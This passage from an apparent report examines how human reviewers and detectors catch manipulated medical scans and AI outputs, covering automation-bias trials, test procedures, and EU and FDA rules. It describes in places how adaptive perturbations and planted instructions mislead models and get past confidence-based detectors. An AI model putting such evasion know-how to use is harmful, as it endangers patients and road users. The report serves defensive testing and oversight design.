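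The physicians instead typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph from a long list of skin diseases. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time, so misleading advice could have lowered this figure by at most 11.5 points. If the AI misleads a physician into replacing one wrong diagnosis with another, accuracy doesn't change, but a lay person choosing between two answers can only be misled into giving up the right one, which always lowers accuracy.

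Xu and colleagues say that the two tasks are not directly comparable. They also report that both groups did worse on cases the AI got wrong if they saw its answer before giving their own, which suggests that physicians were not immune. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes Xu's explanation that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it. This is plausible and agrees with the radiology results by experience level. But the study is stronger evidence that lay people are vulnerable than that doctors are safe.

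### Reading before seeing the output

If anchoring causes the errors, the simplest remedy is to have reviewers record their own answer first. The skin study supports this, but Pesapane's radiologists gained little from it. They followed 36.1% of the AI's wrong ratings when they saw them first, and they still changed a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 33.9% of cases when they had given their own rating first. The two percentages are not exactly comparable, because some of the AI-first errors would have happened without any AI.

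*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) compared showing 70 physicians the opinion of a customised GPT-4 before or after they gave their own. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who saw it second scored 82%, and those using only conventional resources scored 75%. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, though AI-first physicians did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The model alone scored 87% to 90%, so the trial mostly measured how well physicians take good advice. It provides little evidence about bad advice, except that scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases and rose in 36% after physicians saw the AI's second opinion.

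In the trial's second-opinion arrangement, physicians pasted their own answers into the system, and the model tended to repeat them even though the researchers had instructed it to ignore them. In a sample of cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. A hospital that uses disagreement as a sign of manipulation therefore has to keep the reviewer's answer out of the model's input, as well as hiding the model's answer from the reviewer.

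That use is the best argument for reading first. Even when reviewers later switch to the model's answer, they leave a record that they first disagreed, and the software can use that record to send the case to someone else.

### Confidence displays

According to RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, Dratsch suggested after the 2023 experiment that systems could show the probability of each output, but the experiment had not tested this. In the skin study, lay people who saw the AI's answer with its confidence score still lost 14.6 points when the answer was wrong. Showing a model's own confidence is therefore weak protection, even without an attacker.

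The team behind the 44-physician trial tested a stronger version in a second trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 physicians with AI training to diagnose six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations again contained serious, deliberate errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on benchmark tests and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a red, amber or green signal. The researchers calculated each rating by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families.

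Physicians with the reminder and signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% range of 1.4 to 13.9. That is a little over half of the 14 points lost in the earlier trial, although the trials used different physicians and a different version of ChatGPT. This is the best randomised evidence for any remedy here, but the benefit could still be very small, and the design can't separate the effect of the general reminder from that of the case-by-case signal. The signal probably accounts for most of the gain, since physicians can't work out which three recommendations are wrong from a reminder about average accuracy.

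### Explanations

Studies disagree on whether explanations reduce reviewers' errors. In Pesapane's study, heatmaps roughly halved radiologists' error rates, from 36.1% to 17.8% when the AI came first and from 33.9% to 17.2% when it came second. The study's adjusted model shows a smaller improvement, a 44% reduction in the odds of error, which would lower a 36.1% error rate to about 24%. In a randomised study that *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites, biased AI predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 to 11.3 percentage points, and explanations did not help.

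The way Pesapane's team planted the errors may explain the difference. They changed the rating but apparently left the model alone, so the heatmap would have come from the model's original analysis and could have conflicted with the false rating. A radiologist who saw the heatmap highlight a lump beside a reassuring rating would have had reason to doubt the rating. When the model is wrong, its explanation usually fits its mistake. The order of the phases may also have contributed, because the heatmaps came in the last of the three, when the radiologists had already worked with the faulty AI once.

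In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues studied genuine errors made by GPT-4. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, either with no advice or with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a bare diagnosis, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those with no advice, and the researchers conclude that this reasoning helps physicians catch the model's errors.

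The figures support only part of that conclusion. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version 30.4% of the time and the bare diagnosis 30.6% of the time, so the reasoning did not protect them any better against a wrong answer. Its advantage was mainly over the list of five, where radiologists followed a wrong first choice 80.0% of the time. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave only a diagnosis (75%), which accounts for some of the improvement in the radiologists' accuracy.

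It is surprising that the list failed, since doctors use such lists to keep an open mind. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that seeing five named options makes people feel that nothing is missing. A supplier who offers a list as a safeguard should have to show that it works.

### Second readers and training

A second reader helps only if they reach their own judgement. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that British second readers agreed more often with first readers more experienced than themselves, and less often with less experienced ones. The researchers found no harm to the screening service's results. But a second reader who sees the first reader's opinion, or the AI output that shaped it, may repeat the same error.

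The software's role also matters. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* compares two arrangements for breast screening. In one, the AI replaces the second human reader whenever it agrees with the first. This cut second readings by up to 87% in a simulation. In the other, two people read every mammogram, and the AI only flags cases that both cleared, for an arbitrator to review. This found 0.7 to 1.6 extra cancers per 1,000 women in routine use.

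If an attack hides a cancer from the AI, the second arrangement is no worse than ordinary double reading, because the AI can add a review but never remove one. In the first arrangement, the search ends if a single person misses the cancer or defers to the AI. The second arrangement is safer, but it saves none of the readings that the first could save.

Of these remedies, training has the least direct evidence. In the 44-physician trial, 20 hours of AI education did not prevent the errors, but Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done even worse without the course. Clinical skill has better support. Advanced trainees in the breast-imaging study had about a tenth of the beginners' odds of following a wrong estimate, though they had both worked longer and completed a breast-imaging rotation. Pesapane's team recommends teaching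 with cases in which people and AI disagreed. None of these studies tested that approach, but it seems more promising than a general course because it gives practice in deciding whether to follow the AI.

### When an attacker chooses the error

In these radiology and dermatology experiments, the wrong outputs were either planted by the researchers or ordinary model mistakes, not the result of an attack on the model. The neurocritical-care experiment from the first section comes closest to an attack because its model had hidden instructions to mislead physicians, but there too the patient's information was genuine.

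The basic finding should carry over to perturbations and prompt injection. As in the experiments, the reviewer sees a wrong output next to an input that still shows the truth, and can't tell whether an attacker or a bug caused the error. With content tampering, the reviewer's own reading of the input will often agree with the false output, so remedies that rely on independent judgement can't do much.

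Attackers can also choose errors that people are likely to accept. Advanced trainees dismissed risk estimates that were far off, but experienced radiologists followed nearly a third of the ratings that were off by one category. Lowering a suspicious finding by one category can mean a follow-up scan months later instead of a biopsy. Attackers can choose the direction of the error too, and experience seems to help least when the error hides disease.

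The high error rates in most of the experiments probably made participants trust the machine less than hospital reviewers would. Between 17% and 50% of the outputs were wrong, so an attentive participant could learn to be careful, while a hospital reviewer may have seen thousands of correct outputs before the first manipulated one. However, real patients and personal responsibility could make reviewers more careful than volunteers, and no study has measured which effect is larger.

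Confidence displays are the most vulnerable to a deliberate attacker. A perturbation can push the model towards a wrong answer and also towards high confidence in it. Nearly all the adaptive attacks described earlier got past the confidence-based detector, and the skin-disease models that followed planted text stayed just as confident. In most of these cases, a display of the model's confidence would have reassured the reviewer.

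Ratings from other models are harder to fool, but they still depend on the input. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the errors were in the advice, so a model that rated the advice against the unaltered case could detect them. If someone has altered the scan, all the models receive the altered version. Some perturbations fool many models at once, and a convincingly painted-in tumour should lead every model to detect a tumour.

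A false reassurance can leave the reviewer worse off than no display. Let n be the share of wrong outputs that reviewers follow without a display, r the share they follow after a warning signal, and g the share they follow after a reassuring one. If a share p of manipulated cases still gets the reassuring signal, reviewers follow pg + (1 − p)r of the wrong outputs. The display helps only if

p < (n − r) / (g − r)

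Suppose, using invented numbers, that reviewers follow 35% of wrong outputs with no display, 15% after a warning and 50% after a reassurance. The display then helps only if fewer than 57% of manipulated cases get the reassuring signal. If the display shows the model's own confidence, an attacker can push that share close to 100%, and reviewers would then follow about 50% of wrong outputs instead of 35%.

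Showing only warnings would avoid much of this harm, since reviewers would never see the machine's approval. Some would still come to read the absence of a warning as approval, as the breast-screening readers may have done with unmarked cancers. Recording the reviewer's own answer before showing the machine's output is safer against an attacker, because interfering with the model can't change an answer already given.

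## Testing the combined system before and during use

Most of the experiments so far tested either a detector or a group of readers, often on sets of images that were half fakes. A hospital that has chosen a detector, a threshold and a reading routine still doesn't know how many manipulated scans they will catch together. The most direct way to find out is to plant manipulated scans and count how many are caught.

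Gaube and colleagues judge human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a planted scan counts as caught only if someone stops the wrong decision, not if a reviewer notices something odd but signs the report anyway.

### A test procedure

1. List the attacks that the test covers. For each one, state what the attacker can alter, how large the alteration is and whether the attacker knows how the detector works. Include at least one adaptive attack.
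2. Choose the pass marks before anyone sees a result, with a separate mark for each kind of attack.
3. Make the manipulated scans from genuine ones with a known diagnosis. Pass an equal number of genuine scans through the same software without altering their content.
4. Run the detector alone on both sets and on ordinary scans, without showing anyone its flags.
5. Slip both sets into the reviewers' normal work, unannounced and at a low rate, with the flags hidden.
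6. Do the same with the flags visible.
7. For every case, record whether the reviewer raised an alarm, what they decided, whether anyone stopped a wrong decision and how long it took.

The unaltered copies in step 3 are easy to forget. Exporting and re-saving a scan can change its compression or header, and a detector that reacts to those changes will seem to catch manipulation. If it flags the unaltered copies nearly as often as the manipulated scans, its high score is weak evidence that it can detect manipulation.

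Steps 5 and 6 can run at the same time if software decides at random, for each scan, whether the reviewer sees the flag. This avoids the weakness of the breast-screening study, where every reader used the AI in the second round. But a hidden flag might point to a real attack, so someone outside the test has to check the hidden flags every day. The example hospital, with 100,000 scans a year and a 5% false-alarm rate, would have about seven to check each day.

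If reviewers who see the detector's flags catch fewer manipulations than the detector does alone, they are dismissing correct flags, and the hospital should change its instructions for handling them. Gaube and colleagues' preconditions for oversight are a useful checklist for other misses. The reviewer may have lacked information, such as an earlier scan, or may have failed to notice a cue or misread it. The reviewer may also have been suspicious but lacked the time or the authority to hold the report. More training would help with only some of these problems.

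### How many cases to plant

Suppose the reviewers and detector together catch 45 of 60 planted scans. The observed share, p, is 75%. With n = 60 and z = 1.96, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for the true share:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The interval for the detection rate runs from about 63% to 84%, so the hospital can't tell whether its combined system misses one manipulated scan in three or one in six. It would need about 290 planted scans to narrow the interval to plus or minus five percentage points.

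Even after a perfect score on 60 planted cases, the true miss rate could still be about 5%. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses is (1 − m)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when m is 4.9%. To rule out a miss rate above 1% by the same standard, the hospital would need 299 planted cases without a miss.

The total can also hide a near-complete failure against one kind of attack. Suppose the 60 scans comprise 15 each of four kinds, and the team catches 15, 15, 14 and 1. The overall detection rate is still 75%, but the rate for the fourth kind is only 7%, and could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 30%. Even for the two kinds with no misses, 15 cases are too few to rule out a miss rate of 18%. The tester could have produced almost any total by choosing a different mix of attacks.

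A tester comparing two arrangements needs to keep the result for each scan, not just the totals. Suppose reviewers catch 36 of 60 scans without flags, and colleagues who see the flags catch 45 of the same 60. If 12 scans were caught only with flags and three only without, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 4% of the time. If the numbers were 20 and 11, the totals would be the same, but the probability would be about 15%.

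A realistic planting rate conflicts with the need for enough cases, as the example hospital shows.

| Planted scans | Scans needed to plant 60 | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6,000 | About 3 weeks |
| 1 in 500 | 30,000 | About 3.6 months |
| 1 in about 1,700 | 100,000 | 1 year |
| 1 in 10,000 | 600,000 | 6 years |

Planting many manipulated scans in a short time is the fastest way to test reviewers, but it probably overestimates their performance, since people miss more when targets are rare. Five planted scans a month seems a reasonable compromise and also shows whether performance changes over time. Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of AI systems erodes the skills that oversight requires, so a good result from the first month may not last. A new scanner, detector or model version is a reason to run the full test again.

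### How airports plant fake threats

Airport X-ray machines have worked this way for more than two decades, using a method called threat image projection. The software blends a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the live image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the machine shows a message that the threat was artificial, and the screener can then check the real bag. If the screener misses the threat, the machine shows a message about the miss. If the screener raises an alarm when the machine has not projected a threat, staff treat the threat as real and search the bag.

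The method's clearest benefit is that it records how screeners perform during ordinary work. In a 2005 study of these scores, Hofer and Schwaninger advised pooling a lot of data before judging an individual screener. They also recommended using a large, representative library of threats and accounting for how hard each image is. Without this adjustment, a screener who often gets a knife lying flat will look better than one who gets a bomb hidden behind a laptop.

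It is harder to know whether projection helps screeners catch more real bombs, because real bombs are so rare that nobody can measure how often screeners miss them. Some benefit is plausible, since in the laboratory result described earlier, bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses, though they also raised false alarms. But screeners may learn to recognise the stored images or the way the software blends them in, which would raise their scores without making passengers safer.

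### Safeguards for patients and road users

Evans and colleagues' mammogram study shows that planting test cases in a working clinic is feasible. But a permanent programme needs firm safeguards, because a fake tumour could stay in a patient's record and lead to surgery, whereas a fake gun in security screening disappears from the screen when the screener presses a button.

The hospital should use invented patient records for tests, never a current patient's file. Software should stop every test report before it reaches a doctor, a patient or a billing system. Test scans should stay out of emergency queues. Reading them also takes time from real patients. At the ten minutes per lung scan in the CT experiment, reading 60 manipulated scans and 60 unaltered copies would take 20 hours.

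Reviewers should know that tests happen, but not when they will happen. Someone who spots a real manipulation may assume it is a test, so staff need a rule to treat every suspicion as real until the test manager confirms otherwise. The manager has to be reachable within minutes.

The tool that plants altered scans in a radiologist's worklist also needs protection, because an attacker could use it for the same purpose. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight arrangements can become targets. Keeping the tool separate from the main archive and giving two people joint control of it would reduce the risk.

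To test whether drivers react to an altered stop sign, carmakers can use closed tracks with a safety driver, simulators, or recorded drives with the alteration added afterwards. Nobody should run this test on a public road. Remote staff are easier to test, because a robotaxi company can put a recorded scene in their queue and discard the answer instead of sending it to a car. Real requests must take priority, because a car may be blocking a road while someone answers a test.

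### What to do when someone suspects manipulation

The first step is to postpone the decision that depends on the suspect input. A day's delay usually does little harm when the concern is a possible lung cancer. With a suspected stroke, delay could do great harm, so doctors have to proceed using the examination and whatever other evidence they have. In a car, the equivalent is to slow down or stop where it is safe and switch off the automated function.

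One named person should have the power to suspend the system. When Gaube and colleagues tried their documentation template on a hiring system, they found that two formally appointed overseers might each leave a problem to the other. In their radiology example, the radiologist overrides the output, and a clinical lead can suspend the AI tool for the affected conditions and report the problem to the supplier.

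Next, staff should obtain the input again from its source without going through the suspect system. They should retrieve a scan from the scanner's own console or storage before the scanner overwrites the original. For a road sign, they should go back and look at the sign.

Staff should preserve the suspect file exactly as it arrived, because opening and re-saving it may destroy traces of editing. They should make a write-protected copy, record its hash, and keep the model's output, the detector's score, the software versions and the access logs. A road crew should photograph a sign before cleaning or replacing it.

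Finally, the hospital should look for related cases among scans from the same machine, user account or period. One confirmed manipulation makes others much more likely, so a weak detector becomes more useful. Suppose 200 scans passed through the affected workstation and 20 were manipulated. A detector with 39% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about eight manipulated scans and nine genuine ones. Nearly half of its flags would be correct, compared with one in 1,300 in normal use. It would still miss 12 of the 20 manipulated scans, so with only 200 scans it makes more sense to check every one against its original.

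Planted cases can also test these steps. If a reviewer reports a suspicious scan on Friday evening and nobody acts until Monday, the hospital has found a weakness that it would miss by measuring only detection rates.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Suppliers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

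Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, systems must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs, and suppliers must take measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". Neither article applies yet. The EU postponed the rules in July 2026, after the European standards bodies missed an August 2025 deadline for the supporting technical standards and the European Commission argued that companies needed more time.

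| System | Main rules | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as emergency patient triage | Articles 14 and 15 | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| AI medical devices in the EU | Articles 14 and 15, perhaps reduced | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
| Cars in the EU | UN vehicle regulations, not Articles 14 and 15 | Already apply |
| Medical devices in the US | FDA cybersecurity guidance | Current version dates from February 2026, not binding |
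| AI medical devices in the US | FDA guidance on AI devices | Still a draft |

Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that medical devices stay within the Act's high-risk rules. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the July changes, lets the Commission limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply to products whose own safety laws give equal or better protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify those limits. Products already on sale when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hospital could therefore use an exempt device for years.

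The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Its *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) recommends that manufacturers model threats, test security and build in event logging. The guidance isn't binding, but a separate law requires manufacturers of certain software-based devices to show reasonable assurance of cybersecurity. FDA draft guidance from January 2025 deals more directly with manipulated inputs. According to Faegre Drinker's *FDA makes draft guidance available on lifecycle management and marketing submission recommendations*, the draft lists model evasion among the risks to address and discusses how to test the "human-device team". Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that finishing the draft is a priority for the 2027 fiscal year.

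The draft is already affecting manufacturers. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a sharp rise in the agency's AI-specific security questions, even about devices whose only connection is a USB port. In August, the FDA (2026) also published a discussion paper seeking views on how to test devices that use generative AI before sale and monitor them afterwards. All of this guidance is for manufacturers, so a hospital can't assume anyone has tested its radiologists.

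Cars fall under separate vehicle laws. UN Regulation No. 155, which all new cars in the EU have had to meet since July 2024, requires carmakers to assess cyber risks, monitor attacks and report to the authorities at least once a year. It defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical and electronic components, so a carmaker could argue that it doesn't cover a sticker on a road sign. The US doesn't apply this regulation, and its road safety agency's 2022 advice on vehicle cybersecurity is voluntary.

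UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping at Level 3. If the driver ignores a takeover request, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins to bring itself safely to a stop. Ten seconds is far longer than the road patches took to have an effect, but it helps only if the car makes a takeover request.

### Where the wording gives no measurable standard

Articles 14 and 15 set no numerical threshold for passing a test. A system must have an "appropriate level" of robustness and be "as resilient as possible" to errors. Article 9 requires suppliers to test against thresholds defined in advance, but lets them choose the thresholds. If one supplier's users caught 20% of the planted scans in a test and another's caught 80% of the same scans, both suppliers could claim to comply.

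Article 14 comes closest to setting a numerical requirement in its rule for remote biometric identification, under which two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The rule sets the number of reviewers but not how often they must be right, and it doesn't apply to scans. The July changes also loosened the Act's training rule, which now explicitly doesn't require organisations to guarantee any specific level of AI literacy.

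Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in the wording of Article 15 and try to connect its terms with those of machine-learning research. Researchers use "robustness" both for resistance to attacks and for coping with ordinary changes, such as a new type of scanner, so a buyer should ask which of the two a supplier has tested.

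Awareness of automation bias is even harder to check. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier examine how hard this duty is to enforce. They also argue that the Act concentrates on suppliers and so doesn't adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. A supplier might meet the duty with a paragraph in the manual, but in the trial described earlier, 20 hours of training did not stop physicians from following wrong advice.

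Gaube and colleagues point out that compliance criteria for oversight are hard to turn into measurements. They cite a paper by Langer, Lazar and Baum that compares two ways to test for compliance: checklists take few resources but may not show whether oversight works, while experiments are more informative but take many resources and are tied to one setting. A single legal pass mark would not solve this, because the right sensitivity depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do. It would also tempt suppliers to test with easy attacks. A duty to publish measured results and the list of attacks used seems more workable.

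### Whether the reviewer is there to take the blame

Some critics think a human reviewer often protects the organisation more than the patient. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they take the blame for a system they barely control. Mitchell and colleagues add that users currently bear almost the entire burden of oversight, and that governance frameworks barely address whether they can realistically do so.

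Holding a human reviewer responsible for missing tampered content can be unfair. In the CT experiment, radiologists missed most of the removed cancers even after a warning, yet in a real hospital the radiologist's name would be on the report. A policy that a doctor checks every scan would have given false reassurance, because it would have prevented few of those errors.

Measuring reviewers' performance can answer much of this criticism. If reviewers catch one in 15 planted removals, the hospital can no longer present their signature as protection against that attack. It has to digitally sign images at the scanner, obtain independent copies or accept the risk openly. Responsibility then rests with the managers who saw the result and chose what to do. Ben Green, a critic of laws that rely on human oversight, similarly proposes that government agencies be required to show evidence that human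 oversight of algorithms works before they depend on it.

But managers can misuse the same results against individuals. A reviewer who caught three of five planted scans could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from about 23% to 88%, so ranking staff by these figures would mostly reward luck. Hospitals should report results for the whole team and keep them out of disciplinary procedures, unless they show, for example, that a reviewer signed reports without opening the scans. The critics are right about any hospital that measures a poor result but leaves the workload, instructions and equipment unchanged.
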